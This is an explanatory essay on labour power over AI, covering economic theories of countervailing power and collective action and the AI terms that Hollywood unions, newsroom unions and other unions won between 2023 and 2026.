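# Can workers and employees check the power that AI shifts?

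## What gives workers power over how a technology is used?

Workers who use, build or maintain a technology have often tried to influence what their employers do with it by striking, bargaining through unions, signing petitions, resigning and speaking to the public. In recent years, much of this activity has concerned artificial intelligence (AI). Google employees protested in 2018 against supplying AI to the US military, and Hollywood's writers and actors struck in 2023 partly over AI. Staff of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, have written open letters about the dangers of their own products.

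In some of these disputes workers object to what AI does to their own jobs, pay and privacy, and in others they object to what it may do to other people, as when an engineer does not want a model to help choose military targets. People organise more readily for some of these aims than for others.

Both kinds of dispute reflect a worry that AI moves power towards whoever owns and deploys it. An employer who can use software for a task depends less on the people who used to do it, and has less to fear if they refuse. Software also lets managers watch and direct work more closely. Because few companies train the most capable models, a small number of executives and large customers decide how those models get used. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, from November 2026, starts from the premise that the labour market is already tilted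 against workers, and concludes that they need "countervailing power" as employers bring AI in. The institute is a US think tank, and an arm of the country's main union federation is a partner in the series, so this conclusion is unsurprising. The phrase "countervailing power" is much older than these disputes and has a fairly exact meaning.

### Countervailing power

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith coined the term "countervailing power" in *American Capitalism* (1952) for the restraint that powerful firms face from the people they buy from and sell to. Economists had long relied on competition to explain what restrains a powerful firm: a mill that overcharges loses customers to another mill, and a mill that underpays loses workers. In a chapter reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001), Galbraith argued that this no longer described an economy in which a few giant firms dominated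 an industry and avoided competing on price. Such firms were now restrained by countervailing power, as when large retail chains pushed large manufacturers to lower their prices and unions bargained with large employers.

Galbraith thought the labour market was the clearest case. Around 1900, a customer who disliked a steel mill's price could go elsewhere or buy no steel, but a steelworker usually could not move and had to have work. As late as the early 1920s, the industry worked a twelve-hour day and a seventy-two-hour week, with a twenty-four-hour shift every fortnight when the shifts changed. In Galbraith's account, employers' power gave workers two reasons to organise: to protect themselves and to get a share of the profits that the companies' market position brought in. Strong unions therefore developed where corporations were strong, as in steel, cars and rubber. Farm labourers, whose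 employers were mostly small and had little power over them, had no significant union. In California, however, farms were large and farm workers kept trying to organise, which supported the theory.

Galbraith argued that concentrated power tends to produce a countervailing power, though he later admitted to having carried the idea "somewhat to the extreme". He did not claim that this always happens; if it did, there would be little reason to worry about AI. Countervailing power requires people who have the opportunity and the capacity to organise. It also depends on demand. Even unorganised workers bargain well when employers are short of labour, while the strongest union loses ground when demand is weak. Firms can also avoid countervailing power by reorganising their business, as the car and oil companies did when they took over their own distribution to bypass the big retailers.

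Meissner (1953), in the review *John Kenneth Galbraith*, objected that powerful blocs often try to take over the government and can then suppress whatever restrains them. Countervailing power would therefore depend on firm guarantees of free speech and free organisation, which the market does not supply.

### Structural and associational power

Galbraith explained why workers would want power but said less about what it consists of. In *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2000) distinguished two sources of workers' power. Associational power comes from forming collective organisations such as unions, parties and works councils. Structural power comes from workers' position in the economic system, so they may have it even if they are not organised.

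*Forces of Labor* (Silver, 2003), a history of labour unrest since 1870, divides structural power further into two kinds. Workers have marketplace bargaining power when they are hard to replace or can afford to leave, because their skills are scarce, unemployment is low, or they could live on something other than wages. They have workplace bargaining power when a small stoppage at their point in production would spread. The standard example is the car factory, where each workshop makes a component that goes straight into assembly. Selwyn (2007) explains in *Workers' power under global capitalism*, a review of Silver's book, that a handful of people in one shop can therefore halt the whole plant and then the factories that supply it.

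Workers' marketplace power and their power to disrupt production can move in opposite directions. According to Silver, the assembly line stripped factory work of skill, which made individual workers easier to replace but also made the plant far more vulnerable to a stoppage. The distinction matters for AI, where most discussion is about replacement alone. The technicians who keep a data centre running may have little of the marketplace power of an AI researcher whom three rivals would hire tomorrow, yet still be able to disrupt a great deal by stopping work.

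Structural power does little for workers who cannot act together. Monthly Review's *Eras of Power* argues that employers keep depending on labour through every economic change, but that workers can no longer use that dependence when their organisations and shared understanding break down. Silver notes that associational power has historically rested on laws that guarantee the right to form unions and require employers to bargain with them.

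### Exit and voice

Workers who object to something their employer does can leave, or they can stay and press for change. In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice. *Can the refugee speak* (Heins, 2020) quotes his definition of voice as "any attempt at all to change, rather than to escape from" a bad state of affairs, including protests meant to stir up public opinion. Voice can therefore be anything from a private word with a manager to an open letter.

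When some people leave an organisation (exit), it can weaken the efforts of those who stay and press for change (voice). Lowenstein (2025) retells Hirschman's example of a declining public school. Affluent families move their children to private schools, and the remaining parents go to board meetings and write letters without the influential people who left. An extract from Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, reprinted in 1994, goes further and describes voice as "fatally weakened" by the exit of an organisation's most valuable members.

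This is a serious difficulty for AI companies, because the employees with the most marketplace power can also leave most easily. If the researchers most worried about a product resign over it, management loses its best-informed critics as well as some talent, and the next internal argument is among people who were less worried. But a credible threat to leave also gives management a reason to listen to many complaints. Loyalty, Hirschman's third term, affects whether employees leave or stay and argue, since someone attached to the organisation may put up with more before leaving and argue for longer.

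### Why individuals leave it to others

Suppose all the engineers at a firm want it to drop a contract. If it does, they all get what they wanted, including those who did nothing. Adding one signature to a petition hardly changes the chance that the firm will drop the contract, and the signer may lose a promotion. So each engineer has a reason to wait for the others to act.

The economist Mancur Olson generalized this in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act for their common interest, even if they all agree on it, unless something forces them to or rewards them individually for taking part. Olson listed Galbraith's "countervailing power" among the theories that had overlooked this problem. Galbraith had shown that steelworkers as a group would gain from a union, but not why any one steelworker would pay dues.

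Olson saw two things that can lead people to act for a shared benefit. The first is small numbers. In a group of ten identical members, one who acts alone gets a tenth of the resulting benefit, which may be enough to make acting worthwhile, but in a group of a million the share is only a millionth. The second is what Olson (2008), in the dictionary entry *collective action*, calls selective incentives, which reward or penalise individuals according to whether they contributed. Unions have used the closed shop, which makes membership a condition of the job, and the picket line. Professional associations use gentler incentives, such as referrals, insurance and access to journals. Highly trained people generally have better access to selective incentives, and Olson observed that doctors and lawyers usually organised before unions emerged, and skilled workers before less skilled ones.

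Many people do sign petitions and resign on principle. Olson allowed for altruism but thought it seldom mattered in practice, at least where economic interests were at stake, and he considered his theory not particularly useful for philanthropic or religious bodies. A protest against military AI looks more like the work of those bodies than like a wage claim. There is some evidence that conscience leads people to start organising. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which taking part in social and ethical activism strongly predicted whether technology workers engaged in labour organising. It also reports that retaliatory firings and mass layoffs have become more common, and conviction does not replace lost income.

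### When does management give way?

In a simple model, management gives way when it expects to lose more by resisting than by conceding. If workers threaten to leave, the loss from resisting is roughly the number who would go multiplied by the cost of replacing each one. Management weighs that against what the firm would give up by conceding.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 engineers, each of whom would cost $500,000 to replace, and some of them object to a contract worth $20m to the firm. (These figures are illustrative.) If 50 would quit over the contract, replacing them would cost $25m, so management does better to drop it. The break-even point is 40 engineers, or 4%. For a contract worth $200m, it is 400 engineers, or 40%, and a firm will rarely believe that so many are about to quit.

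Fewer workers need to leave if some of them are hard to replace. Suppose five of the engineers lead work that nobody else can take over quickly, and losing any one of them would cost $30m in delay. Losing all five would cost $150m, and 100 ordinary departures would add the remaining $50m, so 105 people would have the same effect as the earlier 400. Seven such specialists could outweigh the contract on their own. A group that small would also avoid Olson's problem, since each member could see that their own decision counted.

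Workers' power depends as much on what management believes they will do as on what they would really do. If 250 people sign a letter threatening to resign and management expects one in five to mean it, the letter puts as much pressure on management as 50 certain departures. Galbraith described the same effect among retailers, who seldom had to withdraw an order because the supplier's fear of losing it was enough.

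The cost of conceding is harder to estimate than the contract's price. If the $200m is revenue, and the firm would keep only a fifth of it as profit, replacing 80 leavers would cost as much as giving up the contract. But the customer may be a government that also buys other things from the firm. If refusing this contract put another $300m of profitable business at risk on top of the $200m, all 1,000 engineers would have to leave for the firm to break even by conceding. Managers may also fear that one concession will invite the next demand. The cost of replacing people can also fall. At $100,000 an engineer, perhaps because software does more of the work, it would take 200 leavers instead of 40 to match the value of the $20m contract.

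Workers, like management, lose from a conflict, and Wright compares one kind of compromise to a stalemate between two armies that can hurt each other badly but cannot win, so they trade concessions to stop the damage. Wright also argued that employers can gain from strong unions once workers' power passes a certain threshold, partly because workers with secure jobs are more willing to accept new technology. Where that holds, an employer that agrees to protect jobs from AI may lose less than it first appears.

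### Three tests of success

Workers and companies both have reasons to call the outcome of a dispute a victory, so it helps to ask the same questions about every case.

Concessions, meaning changes an employer makes in response to workers' pressure, can be hard to identify. A company that drops a project after a protest may have been about to drop it anyway, and executives rarely say whether the protest affected their decision.

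A term is binding if someone outside management can enforce it, through arbitration, a court or a regulator. A collective agreement is a contract between a union and one or more employers that sets terms for all the workers it covers, and it is normally binding. A statement of company principles normally is not, because the executives who wrote it can rewrite it, and they may do so once the people who cared most about it have left.

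Workers may win a concession without changing the outcome if another firm, other workers or a machine supplies what they withheld. This is called substitution. Suppose engineers protest, their firm gives up a $20m contract, and a rival signs it a month later. The engineers have won a real concession, but the customer still gets the system it wanted. Substitution can also be partial. If the replacement arrives two years late or works less well, the protest did change the outcome, and the remaining question is how much.

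### What different workers can withhold

Four groups of workers appear in the disputes over AI, and their positions differ a good deal.

| Group | What they can withhold | What weakens them |
|---|---|---|
| Unionised workers whose employers use AI, such as screenwriters | Their labour, all at once, in a strike | Other workers, or AI itself, may do the job |
| Data workers, who label training data and moderate content | The labels and judgements that AI systems need | Low pay, outsourcing and many possible replacements |
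| Engineers at large technology firms | Technical skill and knowledge of internal systems | Large numbers, and usually no collective agreement |
| Staff of frontier AI companies | Scarce research skill and inside knowledge of risks | Rival companies that can carry on the work |

Employers partly create the divisions between these groups. Sum and colleagues, who interviewed 44 worker-organisers at 28 American workplaces, describe an industry that separates well-paid engineers from contractors, warehouse staff and data annotators, and outsources more and more of the work. OpenAI and Google have relied on annotators in Kenya, India and the Philippines. A strike by those annotators would affect a subcontractor directly and the AI company only indirectly. The interviewees were mostly full-time employees of technology companies, and none were outside the United States, so the study is better evidence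 about engineers than about annotators.

Even highly paid workers may not be free to leave. Many engineers in the United States hold H-1B visas, which tie their right to stay to their employer, so resigning over a contract could mean leaving the country. Some engineers have joined a minority union, such as the Alphabet Workers Union at Google's parent company. That union can recruit members and campaign, but it cannot negotiate a collective agreement because it does not represent a majority of the workforce.

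Frontier staff come closest to the irreplaceable specialists in the example, and there are fewer of them, which eases Olson's problem. But many also own part of the company, because AI companies commonly pay their researchers partly in shares. A researcher who forces the company to slow down or give up a profitable contract may therefore reduce the value of their own savings. Wright's model deliberately simplifies by assuming that no worker owns any stock.

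## What did Hollywood's writers and actors win on AI, and has it held?

Screenwriters and actors mostly freelance from one production to the next, but they have more associational power than almost anyone else whose work AI can imitate. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA set minimum terms for most large American film and television productions. They negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains jointly for the big studios and streaming services.

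The two unions' 2023 strikes won AI terms that an arbitrator can enforce. These terms remove much of what a studio could save by replacing a writer or actor with AI, but they do not ban such replacement. They also give members almost no say over whether a studio trains AI on their past work. Both unions renewed their contracts in 2026 without a strike. The actors won noticeably better AI terms, and the writers won one modest addition.

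### The strikes of 2023

The two sides began far apart, according to a WGA chart of its proposals and the studios' replies. The guild wanted to bar AI from writing or rewriting scripts and to stop studios from treating AI text as source material, the category for a novel or article that a script adapts. It also wanted to keep members' scripts out of AI training. The studios rejected all of this and instead offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology.

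The writers stopped work on 2 May 2023, according to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2023), reported that they could return from 27 September, so their strike lasted 148 days. SAG-AFTRA ordered the actors' strike on 13 July and suspended it on 9 November, after 118 days on strike. Both unions were on strike at the same time for 75 days.

A writers' strike hurts a studio slowly, because the studio can keep filming the scripts it already has. When the actors also went on strike, that filming stopped, and finished films lost their stars' promotion because the strike covered publicity too. Fortune (2023) reported that production had largely shut down across the country by early August. A Ghostbusters sequel had moved from December to the following March, and Sony had taken the next animated Spider-Man film off its calendar. Like the workshops in Silver's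 car factory, each group could halt work that depended on many other people.

By the union's own estimate, the studios were also holding out over fairly small sums. On 24 August the WGA (2023) estimated that its whole list of demands would cost Disney $72m a year, or 0.088% of revenue, and Netflix $65m, or 0.206%. But nobody could reliably price the AI terms, because nobody knew what the technology would soon be able to do. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that studios have always been reluctant to write contract rules for a technology before it has an established use, and attributes the 2023 impasse over AI to that reluctance.

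The studios did shift their position in August. The AMPTP says that on August 11 it made a 69-page offer covering every open item, and the heads of Disney, Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery came to one of that month's meetings, according to Fortune (2023). When the AMPTP published a summary of its proposals, the guild told members that the companies were trying to make them "cave" and complained of "loopholes and omissions", LAist reported. The two sides reached a deal a month later.

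### What the writers won

The settlement added an article on generative AI, Article 72, to the writers' contract (WGA, 2023). It begins by specifying that no AI system is a "writer", so nothing it produces counts as "literary material". Writers' pay and credit depend on this definition, because a studio pays less for rewriting a script than for writing one, and a writer who works from existing material may have to share the credit. Without the rule, a studio could generate a screenplay in minutes, hire a writer to "rewrite" it and pay the lower fee.

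Article 72 gives an example in which a company hands Writer A an AI-generated screenplay and asks for a rewrite. The company must pay A at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the supplement for a writer who starts with no assigned material. The AI draft cannot reduce A's credit or disqualify A from "separated rights", which are certain rights that the writer of original material keeps in it, such as publishing it as a book. If the company then asks Writer B to rewrite A's version, B gets the ordinary rewrite minimum, and A's script counts when the credits are settled.

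An AI draft therefore doesn't reduce the minimum fee the studio owes A, though it may save time. The rule matters less to writers who earn well above the minimum, because a studio can still offer them less for working from an AI draft.

The companies also promised not to publish AI text as a way around the rule. The rule covers only AI text that nobody has published or exploited before, so a studio might otherwise have released an AI-written story as an e-book and then hired someone to adapt it.

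Other clauses require a company to tell a writer when text it provides was produced by AI. The company cannot require a writer to write with a program such as ChatGPT, though it can require software that checks for plagiarism. A writer who wants to use AI needs the company's consent, and the result still counts as the writer's own literary material. One writer defended this arrangement to LAist as "being open to the future", but added that every writer he knew loathed the technology.

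Article 72 gave the guild almost everything it first asked for on source material. On AI writing scripts, the guild got a rule about pay and credit instead of the ban it wanted. The article does not stop a studio from generating a script without a writer, or from hiring fewer writers because each one gets more done. A staffing rule elsewhere in the contract may protect jobs more directly. It requires studios to employ two writers in addition to the showrunner during production on some series, and the WGA extended it to more programmes in 2026.

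LRI Online's *AI And The End Of The WGA Strike* (2023), an analysis written for employers, argues that Article 72 protects studios as much as writers and was not necessarily a union win. The argument has some merit, because American copyright law protects only works with a human author. Studios therefore have their own reasons to keep a person on every script, and Article 72 lets them refuse any use of AI that could weaken their copyright. But copyright does not explain why a studio would agree to pay the full screenplay rate to someone rewriting an AI draft, and before the strike the studios had offered only meetings about AI.

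### What the actors won

Actors face a problem that writers do not, because a studio can use a computer to copy a particular performer's voice or likeness. Such a copy is called a digital replica. A synthetic performer copies nobody in particular, so the studio needs no individual's permission. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023) sets different rules for replicas depending on how the producer makes the copy and whether the performer works on the film.

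| What the producer uses | Whose consent it needs | What it must pay under the 2023 terms |
|---|---|---|
| A replica made with a performer's participation during a job ("employment-based") | The performer's, for making the replica and for using it in new material | The performer's daily rate for each day the replica saves, with exceptions |
| A replica of a performer who has no job on the film ("independently created") | The performer's, in writing, before release | Whatever the two sides agree |
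| A replica of a background actor (an extra) | The background actor's, on similar terms | A principal performer's minimum, if the replica plays a principal role |
| A synthetic performer | Nobody's, unless the prompt uses a named performer's face | Whatever the union can bargain for, "if any" |

For an employment-based replica, the producer must normally give the performer 48 hours' notice before the capture session. Consent must be "clear and conspicuous" and separately signed or initialled, and consent to use the replica must include a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. Consent continues after the performer's death unless the performer limited it. If the producer needs consent after the performer has died, it must ask the performer's authorised representative, or the union if it cannot find one.

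Suppose a studio hires an actor for one day at an illustrative rate of $1,200, then uses a replica for scenes that would have taken four more days. The studio owes the actor another $4,800, and the extra days count towards residuals, the payments performers receive when a production is shown again or in a new market. The replica saves the studio no wages, but it does save the cost of bringing the actor back. The studio also decides how many days the scenes would have taken, although it must estimate in good faith and use objective criteria.

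The exceptions are large. A studio pays nothing extra if the actor's original fee would have covered the additional work. In the contract's example, a guest actor in a major television role works for three days, a replica does the equivalent of three more, and the actor's pay stays the same. The studio also owes nothing for using a replica to change a scene the actor performed in person, for instance by moving them from the front seat of a car to the back.

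A studio that wants to reuse the replica in another production must get new consent and bargain separately. It generally cannot get that consent when it hires the actor, except for a named set of projects such as a trilogy, and it can never do so for background actors. The timing matters because an unknown actor who objects when hired risks losing the part. That pressure remains for the film the actor is joining, because the producer may put consent for that film in the employment contract.

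SAG-AFTRA's contract gives background actors one specific protection against being replaced by digital replicas. The contract covers only a set number of background actors per scene, and a producer cannot use replicas in place of the people it must hire to reach that number. Beyond that number, the contract gives producers more room to use digital crowds.

Producers don't need an actor's consent for many edits, from wardrobe fixes to changes in timing, or when a scene remains "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". In 2023 they could also alter an actor's voice and lip movements to match a foreign language without consent. For independently created replicas, they can rely on constitutional free-speech protection for parody, criticism and biographical drama.

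All these rules are binding because an arbitrator can hear claims under them. But the contract limits the remedy to money. An arbitrator who finds that a studio used an actor's face without permission can award damages but cannot order the studio to cut the scene, so a rich studio could decide to use the face anyway and pay the damages.

The 2023 terms on synthetic performers were weak. A producer that used one in a human role had to notify the union and bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any", which could mean paying nothing.

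### Training on past work

Neither union got control over AI training in 2023. The writers had asked for a ban, but Article 72 of their contract records that the law is unsettled and that each side keeps whatever rights it has. The actors got a promise of regular meetings to discuss what payment, "if any", is due for using their recorded performances to train systems that create synthetic performers.

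Training may prove the most damaging gap in the contracts. Rules about credit and consent govern what a studio does with AI on a particular production, whereas training affects how well AI can do the work at all. Studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission, so a writer who objects to training often cannot sue over it and has to persuade the studio to act. *Artificial Intelligence*, an account by the guild's eastern branch (WGAE) of its campaigning, describes a December 2024 letter in which the guild asked the chief executives of seven entertainment companies, including Disney and Netflix, to stop AI companies from taking writers' work. In November 2025 both branches of the guild and SAG-AFTRA joined a court brief arguing that training on copyrighted work without consent is not fair use.

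The 2026 contracts went a little further. The WGA reports that a company must now notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system, and that the guild can ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The guild cannot block the licence, and the company does not have to agree to pay.

The actors' version shows how narrow the duty is. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), it applies when a producer grants a paid licence to an unaffiliated company for training a publicly available, commercial system. Under that clause, a studio would not have to notify the union if it trained its own private model on its back catalogue, nor, it seems, if it licensed the material to a sister company. The unions will at least be notified of some deals they might otherwise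 have read about in the press, and can use the information when they next negotiate.

### How later contracts built on the 2023 terms

SAG-AFTRA also fought over replicas in video games, where performers work under a separate contract. Those performers struck from July 2024 to June 2025, mainly over AI. A game can need thousands of spoken lines, and a studio with a good voice replica can generate more without calling the actor back. Members ratified a settlement in July 2025, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* identifies its treatment of AI as the notable change, ahead of higher wages and new safety rules. The settlement requires consent for replicas and lets performers suspend their consent to new AI-generated material during a strike. Without that right, studios could use replicas of striking performers to continue production.

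SAG-AFTRA won AI terms in advertising through its 2025 commercials contract, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) called the union's first major agreement since 2022 to be bargained without a strike. The contract adopted the 48-hour notice rule for replicas. It also lets producers get an actor's consent in advance to generate performances for commercials they have not yet hired the actor to make, if they describe those performances with reasonable precision.

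The film and television contract that SAG-AFTRA negotiated in 2026 tightened several of the exceptions from 2023. The clearest example is the phrase "substantially as scripted". A producer could have argued that this referred to a rewritten script the actor had never seen. The Association of Talent Agents explains that "scripted" now refers only to a script the actor received by the last day they performed the scene. Producers will also need consent before using a replica to dub an actor into another language, for films and series that start shooting from July 2027.

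Producers can now build a replica from ordinary footage without scanning anyone, so the new contract applies the employment-based rules to those copies too. The performer earns at least the daily minimum for an independently created replica, plus residuals where a human performance would have earned them. If a studio sells a replica, it stays responsible for how the buyer uses it unless the union approves the transfer and the buyer accepts the same obligations. During a strike, producers cannot use a replica if they would need consent and the performer could refuse to work. They must also have an "articulable business reason" before scanning someone, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*, but they do not have to volunteer that reason when they hire the actor.

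SAG-AFTRA then asked its members in October 2026 to vote on a television animation contract with expanded AI protections (Lang 2026, *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*).

These repairs are a good argument for dealing with AI through contracts that expire, because lawyers for both sides learn where the language fails and the union gets another chance to fix it. The writers made less use of that chance, as their 2026 contract keeps the 2023 protections and adds only the notice of training licences.

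### A synthetic performer in a speaking part

The most contested of the 2026 terms concerns synthetic performers, which became a public issue in 2025 through Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress". Many people expected SAG-AFTRA to demand a "Tilly Tax", under which a production using a synthetic performer would pay a union fund what it would have paid a member. Two studio sources told TheWrap that this was a nonstarter because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The two sides agreed on a test and a procedure instead.

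A studio that wants to use a synthetic performer as, say, a hotel manager with a dozen lines first has to establish that the character meets the contract's definition of synthetic. If audiences would recognise a real actor, the character is a replica and the studio needs that actor's consent. The definition also doesn't apply if a person provides the voice. Nor do the rules cover non-human characters, which studios have long created digitally.

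The hotel manager is a human role that a member would otherwise play, so the studio must notify the union and bargain on a fixed schedule. The studio must show that the synthetic performer brings "significant additional value" to the production, and comparing it with a live actor is not enough. The studio must also explain why it could not use a replica of a real, consenting, paid performer instead.

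If a studio wanted a synthetic performer to play a hotel manager who stands behind a desk, it is hard to see what reason it could give besides saving money. If the manager falls from the roof, the studio could say the scene is too dangerous for a person, but a digital replica of an actor could do the fall. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that replicas and synthetic performers can do nearly the same things, so comparing the two rules out most uses of synthetic performers. He thought a studio might have a stronger case when the character is itself artificial.

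If the union disagrees, it can go to arbitration, but it has no veto. Its remedy is still damages, though these can exceed what a human actor would have earned. Suppose the part would take ten days at $1,300 a day, or $13,000, and the synthetic costs $3,000 to make, saving the studio $10,000. If damages were capped at the actor's pay, the studio would come out ahead on average unless it lost more than about 77% of such cases. If an arbitrator could award three times the pay, or $39,000, that break-even rate could fall to about 26%.

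Delay may deter a studio more than damages would. Crabtree-Ireland expected bargaining and arbitration to take roughly a month, during which a producer has to book locations, sound stages and the rest of the cast. Few producers would delay a production for a part worth $13,000.

The test is weak. According to TheWrap's sources, the two sides did not agree on a definition of "significant additional value", so the first arbitrators to hear a case will largely decide what it means. The wording is also oddly soft, since producers agree that they "do not intend" to use synthetics without such value. RedShark News reports that some people within the union are not persuaded by the provision. Crabtree-Ireland argues that the uncertainty favours the union, since a studio that uses a synthetic anyway risks an expensive ruling. That is plausible for cautious companies with many other films to make,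 but it could stop being true after one or two rulings for the studios. The Tilly Tax would have avoided this problem because its cost would have been certain from the start.

### Have the terms restrained the studios?

There is little evidence on how well the AI rules have been enforced. Neither the WGA's summary of its 2026 terms nor TheWrap's detailed account of the actors' deal mentions an arbitration over AI, though unions and studios often settle grievances privately. In spring 2026, studio sources still described synthetic performers as hypothetical. The 2023 rules may have discouraged studios from trying them, but so may doubts about copyright, the quality of the results or how audiences would react.

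There is firmer evidence that the industry is shrinking. The WGA says in its 2026 summary that a contraction cut jobs and left more writers relying on health coverage they had earned earlier, but it gives no employment figures and does not blame AI. The World Socialist Web Site's *SAG-AFTRA bureaucracy purges the rank-and-file* (2026), a hostile account from the union's far left, describes mass layoffs and a weakened health plan, and says the union dropped hundreds of members over unpaid dues. Mergers add to the pressure. Techdirt's *writers guild* coverage reports that the WGA sued in July 2026 over Paramount's $111bn merger with Warner Bros., arguing that the combined company would make less and pay writers less. A Deadline headline listed in NewsNow's *Writers Guild of America News* reported that the deal had closed.

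Critics' main objection to the AI clauses is that they set conditions for replacing a writer or actor on a production that goes ahead, but do nothing for someone whose production never gets made. The unions would not really dispute that. In a WGA statement (2026), the union's president, Michele Mulroney, said writers had secured the 2026 contract "in the face of industry contraction". The contract's largest gain was $280m in new company money for the health fund.

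The contraction probably also affected what the unions could demand. Galbraith observed that even a strong union loses ground when demand is weak, and the wage terms fit that pattern. Actors' minimum rates rose by 7%, 4% and 3.5% after the 2023 strike, compared with 3% a year in the 2026 contract. Most writers' minimums rose by only 1.5% in the first year, and members accepted higher health premiums and stricter eligibility rules. A union that has to rescue its health plan has less bargaining power left for AI, which may be why the writers' new training clause requires so little.

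Members approved both contracts by wide margins. Writers voted 4,282 to 456 in favour, or 90.38%. Actors voted 91.42% in favour, on a turnout of 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. SAG-AFTRA has about 160,000 members, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA and AMPTP Reach Tentative Agreement* (2026), so about 28,000 of them, fewer than one in five, voted yes. With turnout that low, the vote is poor evidence that members were enthusiastic about the terms or would have struck for better ones, though it doesn't show that those who didn't vote objected.

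The contracts also bind only the companies that sign them, so they don't cover someone who makes a fake video of an actor and posts it online. To address this, SAG-AFTRA supports the NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress against AI deepfakes, and its members signed an open letter supporting it in June (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*). The contracts also don't cover a film company that hasn't signed them and makes cheap productions with synthetic casts. If audiences watch those instead, the studios will lose business to a competitor that pays no union rates, and the cost of the unions' protections will give studios a reason to demand weaker ones.

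Both contracts last four years instead of the usual three. The studios proposed the longer term for stability, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026) magazine, and the union says it agreed only after the employers made the extra year worthwhile. The extra year is a concession because AI has changed so much since 2023, and the unions will have to wait longer to fix any new gap in the contracts. The unions kept the advantage of contracts that expire close enough together for both to strike at once again. The writers' contract expires on 1 May 2030 and, according to Screen Daily, the actors' expires on 30 June.

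## Have unions in other industries won limits on AI?

Hollywood's writers and actors bargain with nearly all the big studios at once. Most other American unions negotiate with one employer at a time, and on AI they have mainly won the right to be told early about new systems and to argue over their effects. A few have won more. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts have a contract that bans fully automated machinery, and journalists at Politico got the company to shut down two AI products.

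### What the clauses do

For *Negotiating Tech*, Kresge (2025) reviewed more than 500 American union contracts and collected technology provisions from over 175 of them. It is a reference work for negotiators rather than a sample survey, so we can't use it to estimate how common such provisions are. In a newsletter on AI and union contracts, Malone reports Kresge's view that recent clauses name particular tools more often and tend to concern process. Some are more unusual, such as one guaranteeing that workers won't be blamed for an automated system's errors.

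| Type of clause | Example | What the employer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Yale must warn its clerical union 90 days before it introduces technology that could substantially change members' work | Introduce it on day 91 |
| Consultation | The New York Times must discuss generative AI in a joint committee twice a year if its technology staff's union asks | Disregard the discussion |
| Bargaining over effects | Three local papers in Washington state must negotiate the effects of changes to their AI rules if the union asks | Make the changes |
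| Retraining | The University of Toronto will make AI training available to staff | Cut the jobs of people it has trained |
| Job protection | The games company ZeniMax must use AI to support workers, not replace them | Dispute what counts as replacing someone |
| Human review | Politico must keep human oversight of AI used in its journalism | Publish AI drafts that an editor has checked |
| Veto | East and Gulf coast ports may not use fully automated equipment | Add machines that still need people, with agreed staffing |

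Most of these limits leave the decision with management. *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (Axios, 2026) reports that the ZeniMax contract also requires the Microsoft-owned company to negotiate before deploying new AI tools. An outright ban on AI layoffs is harder to get. TIME's journalists ratified a contract in May 2026 that *NewsGuild of NY–represented journalists at TIME win new contract* (NewsGuild of New York, 2026) says has strong protections against job losses due to AI, but these may stop well short of a ban.

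*Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology* (Kresge, 2020) describes early contract clauses that let unions block new technology altogether. Staff at EdSource, a California education news site, have asked for a similar clause that would require union approval of AI tools, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*.

The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez surveyed 1,634 American union members in early 2025 for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). Of these, 38% said their contract had at least one clause on automated management or monitoring, and 42% didn't know whether it did. The most common clauses, reported by 23% of members, required notice. Members with contracts from 2021 or earlier reported clauses on automated management or monitoring more often (51%) than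 members with contracts from 2024 or 2025 (36%). This suggests that unions were bargaining over monitoring software before ChatGPT came out, and members' answers did not yet reflect the surge of interest since then.

### Newsrooms

The NewsGuild, the main union for American journalists, has between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI terms, its president told Axios. The contract at Politico has been tested most seriously.

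That contract covers more than 225 journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News. It requires the company to "give 60 days' notice and engage in good-faith bargaining" before it introduces certain new technology, Press Gazette reports. In 2024 Politico launched two AI products without doing either. One put summaries of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on its homepage, and the other wrote policy reports for paying subscribers. No editor checked the output, which contained factual errors in both cases. In August 2024 the union began filing grievances, formal complaints that an employer has broken the contract. An arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. After months of negotiating a remedy, Politico agreed to drop both products, according to NewsGuild's *VICTORY*.

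This is a real concession under a binding term, and it changed what Politico publishes. But the victory is narrower than it sounds. The notice clause requires only bargaining, although Axios writes that Politico introduced the tools without the union's permission. If Politico had given notice, bargained honestly and had an editor check the output, it could probably have launched both tools. The arbitrator also based the ruling partly on the tools' errors, writing that AI "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output" as Politico had used it. AI has improved a lot since 2024, so unions can't count on bad output next time. They can still win when a company fails to give notice, because that breaks the contract however good the tool is. The ruling took about fifteen months and came long after the convention and the debate were over.

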